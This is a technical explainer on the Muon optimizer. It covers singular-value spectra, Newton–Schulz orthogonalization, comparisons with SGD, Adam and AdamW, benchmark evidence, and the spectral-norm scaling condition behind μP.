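# Muon, spectral-norm scaling and the singular values of trained weight matrices

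## Weight matrices, singular values and the optimizers compared

Muon is an optimizer, a rule that uses the gradient of a neural network's loss to update its weights. Most optimizers treat the weights as one long list of numbers, but Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It replaces the matrix's momentum, a running sum of recent gradients, with the nearest orthogonal matrix, so that the step is equally strong in every direction. AdamW had long been the standard optimizer for language models, but developers quickly adopted Muon. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) lists Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the recent models trained with it.

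Muon is closely related to a scaling rule for wide networks. The rule specifies how large the weights and their updates should be, measured by their largest singular value, for the network to learn features. Muon and the rule both concern singular values, as do several methods for finding out what a trained network has learned.

### A weight matrix as ranked input-output pairs

A neural network layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix turns 1,000 inputs into 1,000 outputs, each a weighted sum of the inputs. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, stacks many blocks of such layers. In the GPT-2-style models that Magakyan and colleagues trained, each block has six large matrices, four in the attention mechanism (query, key, value and output) and two in the multilayer perceptron (MLP).

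The million entries of such a matrix are hard to read one by one. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece pairs a unit-length input direction vᵢ with a unit-length output direction uᵢ and weights the pair by a nonnegative singular value σᵢ. To apply W to x, we multiply the component of x along each vᵢ by σᵢ, output that much of uᵢ, and add the results. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions, so the pairs do not interfere. The singular values, listed from largest to smallest by convention, are the matrix's spectrum, which is called flat when they are nearly equal.

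Every matrix has an SVD, and its singular values are unique, but its singular directions may not be. If a singular value differs from all the others, its pair of directions is unique up to a common sign. If several singular values are equal, only the subspace spanned by their directions is unique, and any set of perpendicular axes within it works equally well. A perfectly flat matrix, whose singular values are all equal, therefore has no single top direction.

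During training, each layer's gradient, momentum, update and weights are matrices of the same shape, but each has its own spectrum of singular values. We can infer little about the weights' spectrum from a flat update spectrum alone, because the weights are the sum of a random starting point and thousands of updates.

### Norms and ranks of one worked matrix

The table describes a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with one singular value of 1 and 999 singular values of 0.03. It gives the matrix's three norms, which measure size, and the usual measures of how many directions matter.

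| Quantity | Formula | Worked matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm, ‖W‖₂ | σ₁, the largest singular value | 1 |
| Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F | √(Σσᵢ²) | 1.38 |
| Nuclear norm, ‖W‖_* | Σσᵢ | 30.97 |
| Rank | number of singular values above zero | 1,000 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.9 |
| Effective rank, squared values | exponential of the entropy of pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² | 52.5 |
| Nuclear rank | (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ² | 505 |
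| Effective rank, plain values | exponential of the entropy of pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 922 |

This matrix is almost rank-one by stable rank, but its effective rank, computed on the plain singular values, is within 8% of that of a perfectly flat spectrum. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ mostly because stable rank squares the singular values, which shrinks 0.03 to 0.0009. The 999 small values make up 97% of the plain sum but only 47% of the sum of squares. Stable rank is lower still because it divides the sum of squares by the largest squared value alone.

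None of these measures is right in general. Ordinary rank is useless here because the faintest noise raises it to 1,000. Stable rank was introduced as a robust replacement, and *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) notes that a small perturbation of a matrix leaves its stable rank essentially unchanged. But a low stable rank does not mean that the small directions can be safely discarded. Keeping only the top singular pair of the worked matrix gives an error of at most 0.03 for any input of length one. For a random input, though, the discarded pairs supply 47% of the output's expected squared length, because such an input usually has only a small component along the one strong direction.

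The term "effective rank" has more than one definition in work on language-model weights. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) computes it from plain singular values, the form that Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compute it from the squared singular values. On the worked matrix, the first definition gives 922 and the second gives 52.5. Wang and colleagues also use a normalized entropy, the logarithm of the effective rank divided by the logarithm of the number of nonzero singular values. This is 0.57 for the worked matrix, compared with 0.99 if computed from plain singular values.

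"Nuclear rank" also has more than one definition. The table uses the one from *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025). *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* uses the term for the sum of the singular values divided by the largest, which would be 31. Such measures all equal the true rank when the nonzero singular values are equal, as *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) points out for several effective ranks. They differ only when those values are uneven, which is common in trained networks.

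The choice of rank measure can change the conclusion. Davis and Drusvyatskiy predict that an orthogonalized step will beat an ordinary gradient step when the nuclear rank of the gradient exceeds the stable rank of the activations entering the layer. If the matrix in the worked example were a gradient, it would count as widely spread under their test because its nuclear rank is 505, although its stable rank is below 2.

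The example simplifies and exaggerates a real pattern. Magakyan and colleagues examined the momentum in a 2.8-billion-parameter model during training with Muon. In each matrix they found one outlying singular value, often ten or more times as large as the rest, and a bulk crowded near zero. In the real spectra the bulk is uneven, and the number of singular values falls roughly exponentially as their size grows. These spectra describe the momentum before Muon orthogonalizes it, so they don't show what the spectra of the weights look like.

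### What SGD does to a matrix-shaped gradient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient G from a small batch of training examples and moves the weights against it. With momentum, the rule is:

Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − ηMₜ

η is the learning rate, and μ, often 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Some definitions multiply Gₜ by 1 − μ, which only rescales M. Gradient components that recur from batch to batch build up in M, to as much as ten times their size in a single gradient when μ = 0.9, while components that keep changing sign largely cancel. M can therefore have a quite different spectrum from any one gradient.

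SGD scales the momentum by η to get the update, which multiplies every singular value by η and leaves the singular directions unchanged. If the momentum were the matrix in the worked example, one step would move the weights 33 times as far along the top pair of singular vectors as along any other pair.

*Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats SGD with momentum and Muon as the two ends of a family of optimizers that keep the singular directions of the momentum and raise each singular value to a power p. SGD has p = 1, and Muon has p = 0, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. At p = ½, the matrix in the worked example would have singular values of 1 and 0.17.

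### What Adam does

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, has no place on that line between SGD and Muon. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient:

Mₜ = β₁Mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)Gₜ

Vₜ = β₂Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)Gₜ²

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · M̂ₜ / (√V̂ₜ + ε)

The square, the root and the division all act entry by entry. M̂ₜ = Mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and V̂ₜ = Vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ) correct for starting both averages at zero. Kingma and Ba's default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Apart from the effect of ε, multiplying all gradients by a positive constant doesn't change the step. Each entry of W moves by roughly η at most, whether its gradients are large or small.

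Adam evens out the sizes of the update's entries, but not its singular values. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries are all +1 or −1 has a Frobenius norm of exactly 1,000. Depending on the pattern of signs, its spectral norm can be anywhere from about 32, when all the singular values are equal, to 1,000, when the matrix has rank one.

A two-by-two example illustrates this and can be worked by hand. On Adam's first step, M̂ equals the gradient and √V̂ equals the absolute value of each entry, so the update is η times the matrix of the gradient's signs. Gradient A has 1 and 0.03 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient B has the same singular values, but its directions are turned by 45 degrees, so its diagonal entries are 0.515 and its other two entries are 0.485.

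| Singular values of the first update, divided by η | Gradient A | Gradient B |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 and 0.03 | 1 and 0.03 |
| Adam | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Exact orthogonalization | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Adam makes the singular values of A equal and removes the weaker direction of B, although the two gradients differ only in how their singular directions lie relative to the coordinate axes. Singh (2026) generalizes this contrast in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. Gradient descent multiplies each singular value of the gradient by η, and orthogonalization replaces each one with a constant η. Adam has no fixed function that maps a gradient's singular value to the update's.

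This also matters in full-size training. Singh trained copies of a transformer whose query and key matrices differed only by a rotation that cancels in their product, so the copies initially computed the same function. They remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products were 56% apart in relative Frobenius distance.

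Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. Rotating the whole parameter space slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and that of a small vision transformer by 96%, but barely affected a ResNet-50, an older type of image network. Adam evidently benefits from some property of a transformer's ordinary coordinates. But it trained GPT-2 even faster when Maes and colleagues rotated each layer into the singular directions of its own gradient, refreshed every 200 steps. This is probably because the gradient is close to diagonal in those coordinates, as in case A, so rescaling its entries is close to rescaling its singular values.

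The gradient's spectrum alone therefore doesn't determine the spectrum of Adam's updates, which has to be measured. In *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025) measured it while training a 162-million-parameter GPT-2. The largest singular value of Adam's update was about 12 times the average one, while for Muon the ratio was very close to 1. (For the worked matrix, it would be 32.) The singular values of Adam's updates were thus clearly uneven in that model, but the ratio does not show whether they were more or less even than those of the momentum Adam started from.

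### AdamW and weight decay

AdamW adds weight decay, a steady pull of all weights toward zero. The older practice was to add a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, which puts an extra term λW into the gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that this goes wrong in Adam: the extra term passes through the division by √V̂, so entries with a history of large gradients decay less than the others. Their remedy was to take the decay out of the adaptive part. In the form now common, the rule is:

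Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · M̂ₜ / (√V̂ₜ + ε) − ηλWₜ

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models. The original algorithm differs slightly because its decay follows the learning-rate schedule but not the base learning rate.

AdamW applies weight decay separately from Adam's division, so the decay multiplies the whole of W by 1 − ηλ, or 0.9999 at a learning rate of 0.001. Every singular value shrinks by the same fraction. The singular directions don't change, and neither do the ranks in the table, because they are ratios. Any change in the shape of the weight spectrum must therefore come from the gradient-driven part of the step. A penalty inside Adam's division shrinks some entries more than others, so it can change both the ratios and the singular directions.

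### Why the shape of the spectrum matters for interpretability

Some interpretability methods use the SVD of the weights to work out what a trained network computes. *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and MLPs into singular directions and looks for separate computations among them. Other methods use the shape of the spectrum. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those that random matrix theory predicts for an untrained matrix, and treats departures from the prediction as places where the model has stored what it learned. Related methods fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW and take the exponent as a sign of how well a layer has trained.

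Researchers developed most of these methods on models trained with Adam or SGD, whose updates can heavily favour a few directions. Muon removes that imbalance from every update. If this makes the singular values of the weights more even, the leading directions stand out less and are harder to identify, and an unusual spectrum may reflect the optimizer more than anything the model learned. It is still an open question how much Muon evens out the singular values in real models, and whether this weakens the signals that these methods rely on.

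## How Muon orthogonalizes an update

Muon builds up the same momentum matrix as SGD but evens out its singular values before applying it to the weights. For a weight matrix W with gradient Gₜ, one step of the version now in common use goes as follows:

1. Add the gradient to the momentum: Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ, with μ usually 0.95.
2. Mix in the newest gradient once more and divide by the Frobenius norm: X₀ = (Gₜ + μMₜ) / ‖Gₜ + μMₜ‖_F.
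3. Apply five Newton–Schulz steps: Xₖ₊₁ = aXₖ + b(XₖXₖᵀ)Xₖ + c(XₖXₖᵀ)²Xₖ, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315.
4. Multiply the result by a factor s that depends on the matrix's shape, add weight decay and move the weights: Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η(sX₅ + λWₜ).

Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced the optimizer in *Muon* (2024) and chose the three coefficients for its Newton–Schulz step. The name is short for "MomentUm Orthogonalized by Newton–Schulz". In every case they tried, Nesterov momentum, which mixes in the newest gradient a second time, worked slightly better than plain momentum.

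Dividing the matrix by its Frobenius norm puts all its singular values between 0 and 1, because none can exceed that norm. The division affects the result because Muon takes only five steps, and it determines how far each singular value starts from 1. It would not affect exact orthogonalization, because a matrix and any positive multiple of it have the same nearest orthogonal matrix.

### How matrix products change singular values

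The direct way to orthogonalize a matrix is to compute its SVD and replace every singular value with 1. Jordan and colleagues found this far too slow. *The Polar Express* (Amsel, Persson and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard SVD algorithms make poor use of a GPU's parallelism. Newton–Schulz needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly, and it remains stable in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format.

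To see why multiplication is enough, write X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular and of unit length, so VᵀV is the identity and XXᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ. Multiplying by X again gives (XXᵀ)X = UΣ³Vᵀ, and once more gives (XXᵀ)²X = UΣ⁵Vᵀ. A Newton–Schulz step therefore produces

U(aΣ + bΣ³ + cΣ⁵)Vᵀ.

The singular directions stay exactly where they were. Each singular value σ becomes p(σ) = 3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵, whatever the other singular values are. We can follow the whole procedure by putting single numbers through p five times:

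| Starting value | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.0034 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00034 | 0.0012 | 0.0041 | 0.014 | 0.048 |

Five steps bring any starting value above about 0.0015 to between 0.68 and 1.20. The larger values fluctuate around 1 rather than settling there, because p(1) is 0.701. Near zero the cubic and quintic terms are negligible, so each step multiplies the value by about 3.44, and five steps multiply it by about 485. This brings 0.001 to 0.47 but 0.0001 only to about 0.05, roughly a fifteenth of what the large values reach. Practical Muon therefore raises the smallest singular values only part of the way toward 1.

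Jordan and colleagues accepted the bouncing so that small singular values would grow faster. The classical Newton–Schulz polynomial, 1.5x − 0.5x³, converges to 1, but it multiplies small values by only 1.5 per step, or about 7.6 over five steps. They noticed that errors of up to about 0.3 in the final singular values did not harm training, so they searched for the polynomial with the steepest slope at zero that kept the final values between 0.7 and 1.3.

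The worked matrix from the previous section is an easy case. Dividing it by its Frobenius norm reduces its singular values from 1 and 0.03 to 0.73 and 0.022. After five steps they are 1.07 and 0.73, so the ratio between them has fallen from 33 to about 1.5.

Real momentum can be much harder to orthogonalize. The division pushes singular values down in large matrices. If all the singular values of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix are equal, each starts at 0.03, and an unusually large one lowers all the others further. Magakyan and colleagues tracked the normalized momentum in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that its singular values settle after a short initial period, at levels that fall with model size. In most layers, a tenfold larger model has values about 1.8 times smaller. In some late layers they are up to nine times smaller, so five steps may eventually fail there. The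 paper's failure threshold is a starting value of 0.003, which comes out below 0.1, but this applies to a gentler polynomial, 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵. With the coefficients in the table, the threshold is about 0.0002.

### Polar Express and other polynomials

The polynomial can change from step to step. Early steps should raise small singular values quickly, and later steps should bring all of them close to 1. Polar Express, a method by Amsel and colleagues, starts from an assumed range for the singular values and picks the quintic that minimizes the largest distance from 1 over that range. It then computes the new, narrower range and picks the next quintic for it. Amsel and colleagues proved that choosing the quintics one step at a time also gives the best possible combination overall. The polynomials depend only on the assumed range, so a developer can compute them once before training.

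Even an optimal sequence of polynomials cannot bring every nonzero singular value close to 1 in a fixed number of steps. Each polynomial contains only odd powers, so it maps 0 to 0, and singular values close enough to 0 remain small.

The evidence on whether more accurate orthogonalization helps is mixed. When Amsel and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on a billion tokens, Muon reached a validation loss of 3.340 with Polar Express and 3.398 with the original coefficients. That is a sizeable gain, but the run was very short, at little more than one token per parameter. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that ten steps orthogonalized more accurately than five but gave no better models. In *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) switched to a convergent polynomial and from three steps to seven when training a small image classifier,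 and its accuracy stayed at 93.5%. Magakyan and colleagues found that Muon does nearly as well when it orthogonalizes only the larger half of the singular directions, which may be one reason the extra accuracy made no difference in these two studies. Developers have still chosen more accuracy at the largest scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a hybrid scheme with ten iterations in two stages.

### Update size, weight decay and the parameters left to Adam

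After orthogonalization, an update's singular values are all near 1 whatever the size of the gradient, so only the learning rate and the factor s determine how far the weights move. For a matrix with A outputs and B inputs, the deep-learning library PyTorch offers three choices of s. The first is the original rule of Jordan and colleagues. The second comes from Jeremy Bernstein's derivation of Muon as steepest descent under the spectral norm, and *Spectral Allocation* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it. The third comes from Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI.

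| Rule for s | Formula | 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs | 1,024 inputs, 4,096 outputs | 4,096 inputs, 1,024 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | √max(1, A/B) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bernstein | √(A/B) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Moonshot | 0.2√max(A, B) | 6.4 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

The factor s is also roughly the spectral norm of the update before the learning rate scales it. A different learning rate can absorb the overall difference in size between the rows, but not the pattern within each row. A transformer's MLP has one matrix that widens the signal and one that narrows it. Moonshot's rule moves both equally far in spectral norm, whereas Bernstein's moves the widening one four times as far as the narrowing one. Two models trained with Muon may therefore have had quite different updates.

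Moonshot's rule sets the size of the individual entries. An orthogonalized A × B matrix has min(A, B) singular values equal to 1, so its squared entries add up to min(A, B). Dividing by the AB entries and taking the square root gives a root-mean-square entry of 1/√max(A, B), which shrinks as the larger dimension grows. Multiplying the matrix by 0.2√max(A, B) makes the root-mean-square entry 0.2 for every shape. Liu and colleagues chose 0.2 because this value is usually between 0.2 and 0.4 for AdamW's updates, so matching it let them reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay. In an 800-million-parameter model whose MLP matrices were four times as long as wide, validation loss was 2.789 with this rule and 2.812 with a factor that ignored the difference in shape.

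"Muon is Scalable for LLM Training" added weight decay, which the original Muon lacked. In a run of 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount for that model size, Muon without decay led at first, but some of the model's weights kept growing. Muon with decay finished ahead of plain Muon and AdamW. Decay also limits how large the singular values of the weight matrices can become.

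Muon trains only part of the network. AdamW trains the biases and normalization gains, which are vectors or single numbers. A vector has only one singular value, so orthogonalizing it would only fix its length. AdamW usually trains the token embeddings and the output layer too, although both are matrices, because Jordan and colleagues got the best results that way. Theory gives some support for treating embeddings separately, but the reason for the output layer is purely empirical. Jordan and colleagues also found that Muon works better on the query, key and value matrices separately than on one matrix combining them. This choice affects the spectrum, because the combined matrix has different singular directions from its three parts.

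Orthogonalizing the update adds little arithmetic. One Newton–Schulz step on an n × m matrix, with m the smaller side, takes at most 6nm² operations, while the forward and backward passes through that layer take 6nmB for a batch of B tokens. Five steps add at most a fraction 5m/B to the layer's arithmetic, which is 0.7% for a model of width 768 and batches of 524,288 tokens. Muon also stores only one momentum matrix, while Adam stores two running averages. Muon's main drawback is that Newton–Schulz needs the whole matrix at once, so GPUs have to exchange more data when a matrix is split across them. Liu and colleagues estimate that Muon needs up to 1.25 times as much communication as AdamW.

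### Shampoo and earlier spectral methods

Orthogonalized updates are older than Muon. In 2015, Carlson, Cevher and Carin trained restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network, with stochastic spectral descent. This method computed an SVD of each gradient, set the singular values to 1 and scaled the result by the gradient's nuclear norm. It did not use momentum. Tuddenham and colleagues added momentum in 2022, but accumulated it after orthogonalizing each gradient. Well-tuned SGD still outperformed their method in their best experimental set-up. Jordan and colleagues applied momentum before orthogonalizing and found that this order worked better.

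A closer relative is Shampoo, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2018. It multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η Lₜ^(−1/4) Gₜ Rₜ^(−1/4)

Lₜ is the running sum of GGᵀ and Rₜ the running sum of GᵀG. Bernstein and Newhouse noticed in 2024 what happens if we drop the history and keep only the current gradient G = UΣVᵀ. Then L^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and R^(−1/4) = VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ, and the update becomes

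UΣ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ.

Shampoo without memory thus orthogonalizes the gradient exactly. When it has memory, its sums record which directions have had large gradients over many steps, so the singular values of its updates need not be equal. SOAP, a later descendant, runs Adam in coordinates taken from Shampoo's two matrices, similar to the rotation that sped up Adam for Maes and colleagues. Both methods must store these additional matrices, and Wu and colleagues consider Muon's single momentum matrix one of its main advantages.

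### Adoption and measured speed

Moonshot was the first to show that Muon could train a large model. It used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and then used a variant called MuonClip for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. According to PyTorch, Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. DeepSeek used it for most modules in DeepSeek-V4, citing faster convergence and greater stability. NVIDIA's software for large-scale training now supports Muon.

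It is less clear how much time Muon saves. Jordan and colleagues drew their first evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. In October 2024, replacing AdamW with Muon made the record run 35% faster. They argued that a contest gives more reliable evidence than an ordinary comparison, because anyone who could tune AdamW to the same efficiency could take the record by switching back to it.

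Liu and colleagues made the larger claim that Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training computation in models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They had tuned AdamW by grid search and reused its settings for Muon. In their fitted curves, however, loss falls slightly faster with computation for AdamW (an exponent of 0.054) than for Muon (0.052). This would mean that Muon's advantage slowly shrinks with scale, but the difference is small enough that it could be an artefact of the fit.

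Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found much smaller gains after tuning eleven optimizers separately. No method was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and Muon's speedup fell from about 1.3 times in their smallest models to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the Muon and AdamW models had almost the same average scores on downstream benchmarks, 66.98 and 67.15. Wen and colleagues attributed many of the earlier claims of twofold speedups to weak baselines. In one popular training recipe, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast. They also warned against comparing models partway through training, since rankings can reverse as the learning rate falls. That warning applies to one of Moonshot's most striking results, which compared checkpoints at 1.2 trillion tokens, long before the end of the planned run.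 Moonlight scored 37.2 on the coding test HumanEval, and a matching model trained with AdamW scored 29.3.

Batch size and training length explain some of the disagreement. Another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, placed two Adam-like methods ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to its small batches, which had at most 100,000 tokens in the most heavily tuned experiments, compared with at least 400,000 in their own. Lingle, in *AdamW or Muon?*, used a batch size tuned for AdamW in a 1.2-billion-parameter model and got a best loss of 2.514 with Muon and 2.516 with AdamW. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, Muon was best with up to four times the compute-optimal amount of data, but SOAP, another matrix-based method, overtook it in longer runs with eight to sixteen times that amount.

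Results from 2026 confirm that Muon clearly outperforms AdamW in small models. Goyal and Ramkumar trained with each optimizer for 1,530 steps in a speedrun set-up, and Muon reached a loss of 3.280 while AdamW with warmup reached 3.396. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports that Muon also beat AdamW in grid-searched comparisons at 287 million, 539 million and 1.39 billion parameters. Those models were trained on fewer than five tokens per parameter, so the comparisons don't cover the long runs in which Muon fell behind SOAP.

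The strictest current comparison of optimizers is Track 3 of modded-nanogpt, the code base behind the speedrun. According to Prime Intellect, the track fixes the model, data and architecture, leaves the optimizer and its settings free, and counts training steps instead of time. The model is a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and an entry must beat the target loss of 3.28 by a margin that depends on the number of runs (*A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization*, 2026). The reference Muon entry first needed 3,325 steps, and better settings cut that by 75 to 3,250. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) presents a new Muon variant that saves a further 50 steps, which is less than the saving from better settings.

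*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) compares entries on this track that replace weight decay with a method called Hyperball. Adam took 4,875 steps, almost 1.5 times Muon's 3,325. This somewhat overstates Muon's lead, because the Adam run finished at a lower loss (3.274 compared with 3.278). A tuned version of SOAP, an optimizer derived from Shampoo, needed only 3,125 steps, though each step may take more compute than Muon's. AI agents working for Prime Intellect later brought the record down to 2,930 steps, with Muon as the reference optimizer.

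## The spectral-norm rule for feature learning

Bernstein's version of Muon multiplies each orthogonalized update by √(A/B), where A is the number of outputs and B is the number of inputs. This factor comes from a theory about width, the number of entries in a network's hidden vectors. Settings that suit a narrow network can make a wide one diverge or leave its hidden layers almost unchanged by training. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, traced both failures to the spectral norms of the weights and their updates.

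### What "feature learning" means here

A hidden layer turns an input x into a vector h of n entries, its features. For Yang and colleagues, a network learns features if two lengths grow at the right rate as n increases:

‖h‖₂ is of order √n, and ‖Δh‖₂ is of order √n.

Δh is the change in h after one training step. "Of order √n" means that the length divided by √n stays between two fixed positive numbers, however wide the network. A vector whose n entries all have size about 1 has length √n, so the definition requires the entries of both h and Δh to be of order one. The change per step can still be small, say 0.01 per entry, as long as it doesn't shrink or grow with width.

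This definition of feature learning is weaker than the one in interpretability research, where learning a feature usually means acquiring a direction or neuron that represents something a person can recognize. Hidden vectors can change a great deal without becoming any easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues suggest "nontrivial feature evolution" as another name for their definition and argue that any other reasonable definition presupposes it.

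### The condition and its derivation

Call a matrix's number of inputs its fan-in and its number of outputs its fan-out. The spectral scaling condition is that, in every layer,

‖W‖₂ and ‖ΔW‖₂ are both of order √(fan-out/fan-in).

For a layer with fan-in 1,024 and fan-out 4,096, the target spectral norm is √(4,096/1,024) = 2. An input whose entries are about 1 in size has length of about √1,024 = 32, and an output with entries of that size has length of about √4,096 = 64, so the layer should double the length. For a layer with fan-in 4,096 and fan-out 1,024, the target is 0.5. Token embeddings are an exception because their input is a one-hot vector, which has length 1 whatever the vocabulary size, so the fan-in drops out of the formula.

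Yang and colleagues first derive the condition for a deep linear network, in which each layer computes hₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁, after one gradient step on one example. The upper bound takes one line. No matrix stretches a vector by more than its spectral norm, so

‖hₗ‖₂ ≤ ‖Wₗ‖₂ ‖hₗ₋₁‖₂.

If hₗ₋₁ has length of order √fan-in, then hₗ has length of order √fan-out at most. The training step changes both the matrix and its input, and the output therefore changes by

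Δhₗ = ΔWₗhₗ₋₁ + WₗΔhₗ₋₁ + ΔWₗΔhₗ₋₁.

In each term, a matrix of spectral norm √(fan-out/fan-in) multiplies a vector of length √fan-in, up to constants, so no term exceeds order √fan-out. The same argument applies to each layer in turn, so the bound holds throughout the network.

The features could still vanish, because a matrix of spectral norm 2 can shrink a vector that lies along singular directions with small singular values. The lower bound therefore requires some alignment between each matrix and its input, which random initial weights provide. A matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ multiplies the length of any fixed vector by about σ√fan-out, while its spectral norm is about σ(√fan-in + √fan-out). If the fan-out is at least as large as the fan-in, the spectral norm is at most about twice the multiplier for a fixed vector. In the 1,024-to-4,096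 layer with σ = 1/32, the multiplier is about 2 and the spectral norm is about 3.

For the update, the alignment is exact. The gradient from one example is an outer product, so the step is

ΔW = −η g hᵀ,

where h is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. This matrix has a single singular pair, and its input direction is h itself. It therefore stretches h by its full spectral norm. In the example, an update of norm 2 changes the output by a vector of length 64, or about 1 per entry. Unless the other two terms happen to cancel this one, Δh has length of order √fan-out, as the definition requires.

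The same step looks tiny in the Frobenius norm. The update has rank one, so its Frobenius norm equals its spectral norm of 2, while the initial weights have a Frobenius norm of 64. The update is therefore 3% of the size of the initial weights in Frobenius norm, compared with 67% in spectral norm. People who say that the weights of very wide networks barely move during training are usually using the Frobenius norm.

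The argument needs extra assumptions to cover realistic networks. Later training steps must not cancel the existing weights, activation functions must roughly preserve the size of their inputs, and the batch size must stay fixed as width grows. Fixing the batch size is awkward because larger models usually train best with larger batches, as Gupta, Ngom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending μP*. A batch gradient isn't rank one, so the argument also assumes that it has low stable rank.

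Other scalings can also satisfy the definition. For instance, a network could train only its first layer, and the change would carry through to the later ones. The spectral condition is the largest scaling that works. Yang and colleagues proved that training blows up with width if any of the norms grows faster than the condition specifies.

### From norms to initialization and learning rates

Computing spectral norms during training is expensive, but we can work out in advance which settings produce the right ones. For SGD, up to constants that don't depend on width, they are:

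σ = (1/√fan-in) · min(1, √(fan-out/fan-in))

η = fan-out/fan-in

The first formula follows from the spectral norm of a Gaussian matrix. For the second, suppose one step changes the loss by an amount of order one. To first order, the change in the loss is the product of the spectral norms of the gradient and the update, because both are nearly rank one and point the same way. If the update has norm √(fan-out/fan-in), the gradient must have norm √(fan-in/fan-out), so η must be the ratio of the two, fan-out/fan-in. In the 1,024-to-4,096 layer, the gradient has norm ½, and a learning rate of 4 gives an update of norm 2. The 4,096-to-1,024 layer needs a learning rate of ¼ and a σ of 1/128.

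These formulas reproduce maximal update parametrization, or μP, when we set the network's input and output dimensions to 1 and every hidden width to n. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced μP in 2021. They derived it with tensor programs, a much more complicated technique that tracks the distribution of features in infinitely wide networks. The table compares μP with two older conventions.

| Layer | μP | Standard parametrization | Neural tangent parametrization |
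|---|---|---|---|
| Input, 1 to n | σ = 1, η = n | σ = 1, η = 1 | σ = 1, η = 1 |
| Hidden, n to n | σ = 1/√n, η = 1 | σ = 1/√n, η = 1 | σ = 1/√n, η = 1/n |
| Output, n to 1 | σ = 1/n, η = 1/n | σ = 1/√n, η = 1 | σ = 1/√n, η = 1/n |

Standard parametrization, which most deep learning code uses, makes the output layer too large. At n = 4,096 its spectral norm is about 1, while the target is 1/64. This does no harm at initialization, because random features have only a small component along the one input direction the layer responds to. Training then aligns the features with that direction, and the network's output can grow by a factor of up to 64.

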